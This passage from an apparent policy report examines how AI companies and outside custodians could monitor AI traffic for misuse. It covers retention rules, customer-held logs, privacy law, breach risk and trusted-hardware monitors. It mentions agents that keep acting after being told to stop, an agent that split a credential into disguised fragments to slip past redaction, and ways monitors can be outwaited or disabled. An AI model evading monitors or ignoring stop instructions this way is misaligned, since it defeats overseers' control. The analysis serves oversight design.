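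Attackers can also divide the work among AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Some thieves use the accounts of legitimate businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this as hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If an insurer's account is normally used to draft letters during office hours and one night is used to probe computer networks, the change is obvious only to someone who has the earlier traffic.

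OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. This may be a weaker argument for storing traffic, because each request normally repeats the conversation so far and would often include the instruction to stop. Attacks that span several accounts are a better argument, since no single request contains the whole pattern.

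These examples don't show how long the record should be kept. Anthropic chose 30 days, so an attacker who waited six weeks between steps could prevent those steps from being compared.

### From Anthropic's 30-day rule to two rival designs

By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June, it began to require 30-day retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

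By default, no Anthropic employee could read the business conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

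OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. In this system, automated systems examine related interactions together, but customers keep the content on their own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. In both versions, OpenAI would learn the category and severity of an alert, but its staff would see the conversation only if the customer chose to share it, perhaps to appeal against a suspension.

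Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold only the alert.

Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including many large banks. These customers generally accepted the need for monitoring, but many wanted their own staff to do any human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, welcoming the result. Under EFS, the bank keeps the logs and the keys, and Anthropic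 operates the detection. As The Stack pointed out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that the company can withdraw, mainly for customers' internal applications. Real-time classifiers still checked every request, but for these customers Anthropic gave up the stored records it had called necessary in June. It may have judged that established businesses posed little risk, or that it would lose too many of them by waiting.

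### What has shipped

Anthropic released EFS as a public beta on 23 November. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither seems to have been publicly confirmed by early December. Metz reported in November that OpenAI was testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while the model processed them.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
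|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default, though some customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
| What analyses the record | Automated systems of whoever holds it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs on some platforms |
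| Who gets alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity | The customer, and Anthropic without the content |
| Who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Main exceptions | Longer retention for flagged content or legal duties | OpenAI keeps and reviews images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Some features, such as file storage, fall outside it |
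| Status in early December | The default for these models | Tests with early customers | Public beta |

Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that an alert under EFS, called a "Safety Case", lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to the same article. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both accounts could be right if the team looks up the numbers in the company's ordinary logs. A customer without such logs would then be unable to investigate its alerts properly.

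Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years even under ZDR, but does not make clear whether this exception also applies to EFS. If it does, Anthropic could keep the most sensitive conversations after promising not to keep any.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS gives customers "complete privacy". That describes the customer's privacy from Anthropic. But if a bank employee pastes a client's details into a prompt, EFS creates a 30-day record of them that ordinary ZDR wouldn't. The record stays with the bank, which probably had the details already, so the added risk to the client may be small.

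Neither design covers private individuals, who have less bargaining power than the customers who got the new protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

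### When the AI company is the outside monitor

Third-party custody usually means that an outsider monitors an AI company. EFS and Private Safety Processing reverse these roles. The business customer is the operator because it runs the agents, and the AI company is the outsider whose software reads the traffic. Both designs let the operator keep the record, the keys and the full alerts, which gives it back some of the powers that outside monitoring was meant to remove.

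The customer doesn't regain much control over what the monitor reads. The customer's requests have to pass through the AI company or a cloud provider, so whichever company handles them can record the traffic. Anthropic also refuses to run batch jobs or its hosted agents under EFS, so customers can't use either to avoid the monitor.

The customer has more control over the record afterwards. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, which covers the encryption feature in general, warns that the company can't recover data if a customer deletes the key. Metz reports that the scans are occasional, so an employee who had misused a model and had the right permissions might be able to destroy the evidence before a scan found it. Anthropic would presumably notice that a scan had failed, much as a custodian would notice that a feed had stopped, and could also keep a hash of each record to detect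 later changes.

Control of the alerts matters more. If a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, the bank has every reason to investigate. But if the customer is a front company for the attackers, they receive the alert themselves and learn that they need to change their methods. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, though a corrupt employee on the security team of a respectable firm would get the same warning.

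The AI company also has to decide how to respond to alerts without seeing the transcripts behind them. Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts a month, of which 10 are malicious. If it flags 90% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer who could read the transcripts could sort the correct alerts from the false ones. If the AI company sees only the category and severity of each alert, it would have to suspend many innocent customers or rely on customers' own explanations. A criminal could give the same explanation as a legitimate security firm, that the flagged attack was an authorised test.

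The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how its system would handle false positives. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among their challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and describes the area as still open.

These designs are workable because the AI company can cut the customer off. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that haven't set up the required retention, and both companies can act on an alert without reading the conversation behind it. A custodian monitoring an AI company would not have this power. If the developer in the running example held the records, keys and full alerts for its own 10,000 agents, and the custodian received only the alert categories, the developer could dismiss every alert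 as a false alarm.

A custodian that accepted such an arrangement would therefore need something in return, most obviously the right to read the transcripts behind serious alerts. It could read them on the operator's premises, with the operator keeping a record of what the custodian read. A person would then see a small part of the traffic, but the custodian wouldn't have to rely on the operator's account of what had happened.

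### Sending users' content to a custodian in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs information about identifiable people, which includes much of what users type. Under the law, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. If a Dutch insurer builds a claims assistant on an AI company's model, the insurer is normally the controller and the AI company its processor. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its own API, while Amazon and Google have that role for the versions they manage.

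A processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so the AI company can't simply forward the insurer's traffic to a custodian. A custodian that decides for itself what to search for, in order to protect the public, isn't following the insurer's instructions, so it would probably count as a controller and need its own legal basis for reading the data. Businesses told Anthropic that adding even an ordinary data vendor meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts, which is partly why EFS uses the cloud accounts those businesses already have.

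Under the GDPR, an organisation can generally reuse personal data only for a purpose compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a suitable law allows it. Checking a service for attacks is closely connected to providing it. Sending the same conversations to an outside body that studies how AI systems misbehave is harder to justify, though encryption and strict access rules would help.

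Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. It doesn't forbid a full copy, but the custodian would have to explain why a sample, or a copy without names, wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's example of best-of-N jailbreaking is a reason to keep some weeks of traffic from every account, but not to keep several years of it or to tell the custodian who the users are.

Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects. An organisation needs explicit consent or another ground from a short list, which doesn't include a company's own legitimate interest. Users also write about relatives and colleagues who haven't consented. A custodian would probably need a law that specifically permitted it to receive all the traffic from a consumer chatbot.

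Replacing names with codes may help, as a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice shows. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked a bank's shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that can't identify the people who wrote it. But the Board still had to tell those people about the recipient when it collected their comments. An AI company should therefore tell users who the custodian is before sending it any of their traffic. Conversations are also harder to anonymise than comments on a bank, because a user who mentions her job, town and illness may be identifiable without her name.

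If the custodian is outside the EU, the rules on transfers abroad also apply, even if the custodian only reads the data remotely from a European server. Since 2023, American companies have been able to receive European data by joining the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. But only organisations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join, which excludes most non-profits. A non-profit like METR would probably have to use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, and the sender would have to assess whether American surveillance law undermined them.

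### Private auditors and government hosts

In the United States, the main law on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With some exceptions, it forbids companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the content of users' communications. Its coverage of chatbots is unsettled. The Act protects content held by a data-processing service only if the company isn't authorised to read it for purposes other than storage or processing, so broad terms of service may weaken that protection. The ban doesn't apply to a company's purely internal systems, such as the 10,000 coding agents.

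User consent is one of the exceptions, so an AI company could probably send conversations to a private auditor if its terms clearly said it would. Copying conversations live raises a further problem under wiretap laws, because some states, including California, require all parties to a confidential communication to consent.

A government host faces tighter limits. The Act lets a company give records other than content to a private body, but generally not to a government agency without legal process. Even an alert with no prompt attached might count as content, since the legal definition includes information about a communication's meaning, and the label "biological weapons" reveals part of that meaning. A company may volunteer content to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. This exception could cover an alert about an imminent attack, but not a continuous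 feed.

The US Constitution also restricts government searches, and those limits may apply to a private custodian. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an email company's filter flagged one of four images attached to a message, and the company forwarded the message to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and the other attachments. The centre is a private non-profit, but a federal appeals court held that its special legal powers and duties made it a governmental entity, and that opening the email was a search. If Congress gave a non-profit custodian similar duties, courts might treat its monitor the same way.

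Europe's highest court has been even more sceptical of government access. In 2014, it struck down an EU directive that had made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, but not their content, for at least six months. A year later, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems over data transfers to the United States, it ruled that giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A European regulator would have great difficulty defending a monitor that it hosted for all chatbot conversations. Its legal position would be stronger if a private custodian ran the monitor and passed on only specific, serious cases.

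### Lawyers, doctors and bankers

Some users have promised their own clients secrecy. An American lawyer who shares privileged material with an outsider may lose the right to keep it out of court, and most federal appeals courts don't make an exception for sharing it with a government agency. Under German criminal law, lawyers and doctors can go to prison for revealing clients' secrets. They may use outside service providers whose help they need, as long as they bind those providers to secrecy. A custodian that monitors for the public's benefit isn't helping the lawyer with a case, so it may not qualify as such a provider.

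In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows a hospital to let an AI company hold patient data if the company signs a contract with the required protections. Anthropic offers such contracts, and they don't require immediate deletion. A custodian working for the AI company would need a similar contract and could use the data only as the hospital's contract allowed. Removing 18 kinds of identifier would take the data out of HIPAA's scope, but it would also remove some of the context that a monitor needs.

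When an American bank reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities, it may not reveal that the report exists, even to the client concerned. If the bank used an AI agent to draft the report, a mirror of the agent's traffic would reveal the report's existence to the custodian. Swiss law makes breaches of banking secrecy punishable by up to three years in prison.

An operator could exclude these professions' traffic from the mirrored copy, but attackers would then have a good reason to steal a law firm's credentials to avoid the monitor. Running the monitor where the records are already kept seems to suit these users better. Anthropic's customers made a similar request when they said that only their own trained staff should review privileged or non-public material.

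### A monitor pointed at something else

The rules above limit what a custodian may do with the conversations today, but the civil-liberties objection concerns how someone might later use the same system. A new sentence in a monitor's instructions may be enough to change its target, so a monitor built to find requests for biological weapons could soon be used to search for people who ask about abortion or plan a protest. After Anthropic introduced its retention rule, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described safety monitoring and potential government visibility as adjacent concepts.

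Apple faced the same objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. It abandoned the plan in 2022, and the next year it accepted its critics' argument, saying that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. It did so even though its system could only match known images and was much less flexible than a language model.

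The purposes of AI monitoring have already widened a little. In June, Anthropic justified its retention rule mainly by citing attacks such as jailbreaking, espionage and extortion. By November, EFS was also looking for agents that went beyond what their users intended. Few customers would object to that purpose, but it was added without collecting new data, and a less welcome one could be added the same way. OpenAI's exception for images of child abuse shows that the law can override a promise of zero retention, and a legislature could extend such exceptions to other kinds of content.

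AI companies already keep and scan consumers' conversations, so a government that wanted to search for dissidents could put pressure on them even without a custodian. This danger is much smaller for business traffic under zero data retention (ZDR), which leaves no record to search unless the traffic is kept for monitoring. A custodian that served several AI companies would also give a government one place to apply pressure instead of several.

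Another reply is that outside custody can make the monitor's purpose harder to change. An operator that runs the monitor alone can rewrite its instructions in private. With a custodian, the list of dangers could be public and any addition could require both parties' approval, with signed limits that the software enforces. This would protect users well against a careless or overzealous auditor, but less well against a government with power over both parties, which is presumably why Apple wanted its sources in different jurisdictions.

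Narrow alerts are a weaker safeguard than they appear. An alert containing only a category and an account number reveals almost nothing about an innocent user, but it would be enough to identify a dissident if the category were political. Deleting stored traffic after 30 days helps more, because the monitor can then apply a new instruction only to the last 30 days of traffic, though a court can order a company to keep stored chats for longer.

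The privacy objection is strongest for consumer chatbots, where people discuss their private lives, and much weaker for a developer's internal agents, whose traffic is mostly code and experiments. A copy of the internal traffic would still include messages from the staff who assign the tasks. In Germany, an employer that has a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, and a system that copies their agents' traffic would very likely qualify.

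## How much risk does a second copy of the data add?

If a custodian holds a copy of the traffic, a thief who can't get into the operator's systems can try the custodian's instead. Privacy law limits what the custodian may do with that copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing it.

### What a thief would find

The operator already holds the same text as the custodian, but it is usually spread over many products, teams and databases. The custodian has to gather it in one place so that the monitor can compare accounts and agents, which saves a thief the work of collecting it.

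Companies that build products on AI models often send every prompt and response to an outside logging service to help them find bugs. Pan's *The AI Observability Leak* describes a security team that discovered its company was doing this without a data-protection contract. The logs contained customers' medical summaries, secret payment keys that support staff had pasted in by accident, and a confidential memo about an acquisition. The service kept the logs for 400 days. Pan doesn't identify the company, so readers can't check the story, but people do paste whatever they are working on into prompts.

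Credentials are the most urgent problem because they give access to other systems. If one in 10,000 of the running example's roughly 100,000 transcripts a day contained a working password or key, a 30-day store would hold about 300 such transcripts. It would also hold much of the developer's source code.

The store would also show what the monitor misses, because the custodian keeps a score for each transcript. A thief could look for harmful actions that scored low and copy the method. With millions of scored transcripts, the thief could train an imitation of the monitor and practise attacks against it in private.

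When several operators share a custodian, one breach can expose all of them. Suppose five developers need a custodian, and any custodian has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year. If each developer uses a separate custodian, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, but each breach exposes only one developer. If they share a custodian, the chance is 3%, but a breach exposes all five. The average number of developers exposed is 0.15 a year in both cases. A shared custodian could afford better security, but a foreign intelligence service would also have more reason to break into it.

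### The arithmetic of two copies

Suppose the operator has a 2% chance of leaking the data in a given year and the custodian has a 3% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 4.9%

Suppose the operator's copy has a 2% chance of leaking each year and the custodian's copy has a 3% chance. The second copy then makes a leak in any given year about two and a half times as likely. Over five years, the chance rises from about 10% to 22%. The 2% and 3% are assumptions, since there are no custodians of this kind from which to estimate a rate.

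The risks are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose one percentage point of each risk comes from a break-in at a cloud company that both organisations use. The chance of at least one leak then falls to about 4.0%, because some leaks at the custodian would happen in years when the operator's copy also leaked. But the chance that both copies leak in the same year rises from 0.06% to about 1%.

Shared software can have the same effect. In 2026, attackers tampered with TanStack, a collection of open-source packages for building websites. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, this affected the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps, but the company found no malware signed in its name, and customers' passwords and API keys were safe. A custodian whose engineers used the same packages could have been affected at the same time, wherever it kept its servers.

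Shared staff can raise the operator's own 2% risk. If the custodian's analysts have logins at the operator, a thief who steals a login can enter the operator's systems without accessing the custodian's store.

### Mixpanel and the Anthropic contractors

No custodian has yet leaked a copy of AI traffic, but other contractors to AI companies have had breaches. Mixpanel, an analytics company, tracked how people used OpenAI's developer website. In November 2025, attackers got into some of its systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs. They did not get chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

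OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November and stopped using Mixpanel. Its notice mentioned only API users, but in December OpenAI corrected it to include some people who had sent help requests about ChatGPT or logged in to the developer site.

The damage was limited because OpenAI had never sent Mixpanel any conversations, whereas a custodian would have them. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion by 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November. If the dataset had contained working credentials, the thieves could have used them for more than two weeks before OpenAI knew which ones to cancel.

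At Anthropic, the weak point was people who already had some access. The contractors who obtained an API key to Mythos Preview in 2026 worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate models' answers. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors before April 2026.

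In the same month, Bloomberg reported that a group from an online forum was using Mythos Preview without permission. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group also used information from a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to find the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor. The public accounts don't establish whether this was the incident in Anthropic's risk report.

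The group needed a login held by an employee of one outside firm and clues, leaked by another, about where to look. A custodian would be one more such firm, even if it guarded its own archive well.

### Why the SEC removed names from its trading record

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central record of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, required the exchanges to build it after the "flash crash" of 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% within minutes during the crash, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Before the CAT, investigators had to piece together records from separate markets and could rarely follow an order through all of them.

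Under the original plan, brokers had to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. In 2020, the SEC let them stop reporting Social Security numbers and full dates of birth. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) then dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for most individuals. In January 2026, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this change to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and approved the deletion of the details the CAT already held.

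Regulators now see a code instead. The broker scrambles a customer's Social Security number, and the CAT converts the result into a code that the broker doesn't know. All the customer's trades carry that code, whichever broker handles them. A regulator who needs the name has to ask a broker for it.

The SEC said in 2025 that criminals had become more sophisticated, and that a central store of names was no longer worth the risk when regulators could get the names from brokers. It cited a warning that a thief who knew someone's name, address and recent trades could impersonate that person and get into their account. It based the decision on the danger of a breach and didn't point to any breach of the CAT.

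The SEC also admitted that the change would make regulators less efficient. Finding the name behind a code now takes an extra request. Starting from a name is harder, because an investigator may have to contact every broker to find out where that person has accounts. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that regulators would be slower to spot manipulation. It added that thieves could still steal the same personal details from banks and brokers.

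A thief who stole the scrambled Social Security numbers could still work out the originals. There are only about a billion possible numbers, so the thief could scramble them all and look for matches, as a trade group warned the SEC. The CAT's operators replied that they keep the scrambled numbers in an isolated database that very few staff can open. The operators can't delete the scrambled numbers, because the system uses them to recognise customers who already have a code.

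A custodian of AI traffic could use account codes in the same way, but they would give less protection. In the CAT, names were in separate fields that the SEC could remove without touching the trades, while chatbot users mention personal details anywhere in the text. Requesting names is also more awkward when the custodian suspects the operator, because the operator learns from each request what the custodian is looking at.

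In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and keep personal information out of it (SEC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC concluded that the CAT was still necessary, so it apparently finds the record useful even without that information.

### When a court wants the copy

Courts can also order the owner of a record to keep it or hand it over, and good security can't prevent that. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether the chatbot had reproduced their articles.

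On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after 26 September, but it still had to keep the ones it had already set aside.

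The two sides then argued over which chats the publishers could see. OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million, but later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order restricted who could read the chats and how they could use them.

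A custodian could receive similar orders even if nobody had sued it, because lawyers in US civil cases can demand records from outsiders. If the custodian normally deleted traffic after 30 days and a court suspended deletion for as long as it did at OpenAI, the custodian would hold about five and a half months of traffic. A small non-profit custodian might have less money than OpenAI to contest the order.

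A second copy would add the most legal risk for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the custodian's copy might be the only record of their conversations that lawyers could demand. Encryption would offer little protection if the court could order whoever holds the keys to decrypt the copy. Routine deletion would help only with data deleted before anyone expected a lawsuit.

### Ways to protect the copy, and what the monitor loses

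In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend layers of technical, physical and legal protection against both outside attackers and insiders. Applied to a custodian's store, most of these protections also make misbehaviour harder to detect.

Shorter retention is the simplest way to reduce the risk from a second copy. If the custodian deletes traffic after 7 days instead of 30, a single theft exposes at most 7 days of traffic. The benefit is smaller if the thief goes unnoticed for 60 days and copies new traffic as it arrives, because the thief then gets 67 days of traffic instead of 90.

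Short retention can destroy needed records when somebody discovers a problem late. Investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July 2026 to study events between 26 June and 13 July. A custodian with 30-day retention would have lost the first three days of that period, and one with 7-day retention would have lost all of it, unless an earlier alert had led it to save the records. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could check its 133 million unfiltered contractor chats only by returning to the raw transcripts, which covered eleven months. With 30-day retention, only about 12 million would have been left.

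The operator could also redact sensitive text before sending the copy. Pan suggests sending basic facts such as token counts and tool names unchanged, replacing user names with codes, and replacing personal details and keys in prompts with labels. The operator would never send some material, such as database rows and working credentials. Pan estimates that redacted text keeps 90% of its value for fixing bugs, but doesn't say how he measured this. Redaction would probably reduce the text's value more for monitoring, because a monitor may need those database rows to tell whether an agent stole data.

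Consistent labels would avoid some of this loss. If the software always replaces a particular credential with "key 17", the monitor can follow key 17 from a configuration file to an outgoing message. But redaction software misses some sensitive data. A simple pattern search finds a normal email address but not one spelled out in words. It would also miss a credential that an agent had split into disguised fragments, as one did in OpenAI's internal test. Redaction also lets the operator once again choose what the monitor reads.

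The agents' own credentials are easier to protect. If each key expires after an hour, a thief can't do much with the keys in last week's transcripts, and the monitor still has the same information.

#### Splitting the key

The custodian could encrypt its archive and divide the key among several parties. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key K is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

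f(x) = K + a·x

The slope, a, is a random number. The operator receives the value f(1), the custodian f(2), and a third party, such as a regulator, f(3). Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the key, but one value alone fits every possible key. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single value doesn't even hint at the size of the key.)

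A thief who copied the archive would also have to steal two of the three shares. If each holder had an independent 3% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance of at least two losses would be about 0.26%.

The monitor still has to read the traffic before the custodian locks it away, so an intruder who is already inside could copy new text as it arrives, unless the monitor runs in a trusted execution environment. Searching old traffic for something the monitor wasn't checking for at the time also requires two of the holders to agree to unlock the archive. The custodian and the regulator have enough shares between them to do this without the operator, but getting the regulator's agreement might take days.

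#### Disconnecting the store

The custodian could also keep the archive on machines that can't send data out. Traffic would arrive through a data diode, a link with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. A remote attacker might get malicious code in with the traffic but would struggle to get the archive out. This would also help if a transcript contained instructions meant to trick the monitor into sending data to an attacker.

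The monitor would have to run on the isolated machines too, so the custodian couldn't rent the operator's best model over the internet and might have to use a weaker one. The machines would also need a link for sending out alerts. If the link allowed only one 100-byte message a minute, leaking 12 terabytes would take more than 200,000 years, but a stolen credential could fit in a single message. Analysts would have to go to the machines to read a transcript, so they would struggle to assess an alert within the 30 minutes that OpenAI expects of its own staff.

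### A record that the operator can't delete

A second copy also has a security benefit, because it can preserve evidence if the operator's copy is deleted. Intruders often delete logs to hide what they did, and an employee or an agent with enough access could do the same.

With a custodian, somebody who wanted to tamper with the evidence would have to destroy or alter both copies. If the operator had a 2% chance of losing its records in a year and the custodian independently had a 3% chance, the chance of losing both would be 0.06%. If they shared a cloud company, as in the earlier example, it would be about 1%. A custodian that wants to preserve evidence should therefore use a different cloud company from the operator, even though sharing one slightly reduces the chance of a leak.

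Hashes alone wouldn't provide this benefit, because they can prove that the operator deleted a transcript but can't show what the agent did.

The custodian also has to control when it deletes its copy. If it erased records whenever the operator asked, it would offer no protection against an operator with something to hide. It would still have to respect users' legal rights to erasure, but it could check an unusually large batch of requests first. An encrypted archive with a split key would survive the loss of the operator's logs, and a thief who copied it could not read it without two of the key shares.

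## Can a monitor read traffic that its custodian cannot?

Splitting the key protects an archive in storage, but a monitor has to read transcripts to judge them, so some computer has to decrypt them. Whoever controls that computer can normally read them too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let the monitor read the transcripts without letting the computer's owner read them.

### How a machine can prove what it is running

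On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program, so an administrator can too. Many TEEs prevent this by encrypting data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The processor keeps the key where no software can reach it, so the operating system handles only ciphertext. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, debugging tools, which normally let an engineer pause a program and look inside, don't work in a TEE.

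None of this would help the operator if the program in the TEE simply sent every transcript to the custodian. The operator therefore has to find out which program is running before it hands over any data. It can do this through attestation:

1. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
2. The operator sends the machine a new random number, called a nonce.
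3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The operator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it has inspected.
5. If they match, the operator encrypts its transcripts with a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as:

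σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce prevents the host from changing the program and then replaying an old statement. A large monitor also needs a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia's H100 has its own sealed mode and can encrypt what it exchanges with the main processor. It also has its own attestation, so the operator has to check both chips.

An attestation covers only what went into the hash. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps in the measurement in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If a setting changes what the program does but isn't measured, someone can alter it without affecting the attestation. The software flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for 133 million chats was such a setting. A sealed monitor with a similar unmeasured flag could read nothing for months and still produce valid attestations.

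### Signing a plan

Once both sides know which program is running, they still have to agree on what it may look for. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a protocol for this, and *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a prototype. The protocol is mainly intended for AI companies monitoring their customers, but a custodian could use it to monitor an AI company.

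The two sides write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted outputs. Each step is either a short program whose exact text both sides sign, or an instruction to a named model whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

Suppose the custodian in the running example wants to know whether the coding agents are moving credentials where they don't belong. The developer encrypts each transcript with the sealed machine's public key, and either side can store the encrypted transcripts, since only the machine can decrypt them. The custodian then submits a question, such as whether an agent copied a credential that its task didn't require. The machine checks the question against the scope in the plan, and would reject one about a new training method without running it. If the question is within scope, the machine decrypts the transcripts, the model generates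 an answer, and a filter controls what leaves the machine.

The filter can be ordinary code with fixed rules. If it can output only a 0 or a 1, each run releases at most one bit, even if the model misbehaves. In the prototype's example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The filter blocks raw text and personal details, and applies a minimum group size of three to the counts.

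Neither side can widen the scope alone, because any change to the plan needs new signatures from both. The scope check is less certain than a signature, though, because a language model has to compare a question in plain English with a written policy, and a cleverly worded question might get through.

Agreeing on a plan could take a long time. *Auditor in a box* compares it to drafting a contract, where the wording matters just as much. For example, if the plan doesn't define "credential", the monitor might flag thousands of dummy passwords in test files. The prototype includes a tool that estimates how many false alarms and missed cases a given wording would produce, so the two sides can use those estimates when they negotiate the wording.

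### Appeals without showing the transcript

Suppose the monitor flags an agent for copying a key, and the developer says it was a dummy key for testing. The custodian can't open the transcript to check. Under the protocol, the developer can correct a small error in the data, such as a typo that triggered the flag, and have the machine rerun the test. Or the developer can propose another question whose answer would clear it, such as whether the key appears in the project's list of dummy keys. The machine evaluates either appeal under instructions that both sides have signed.

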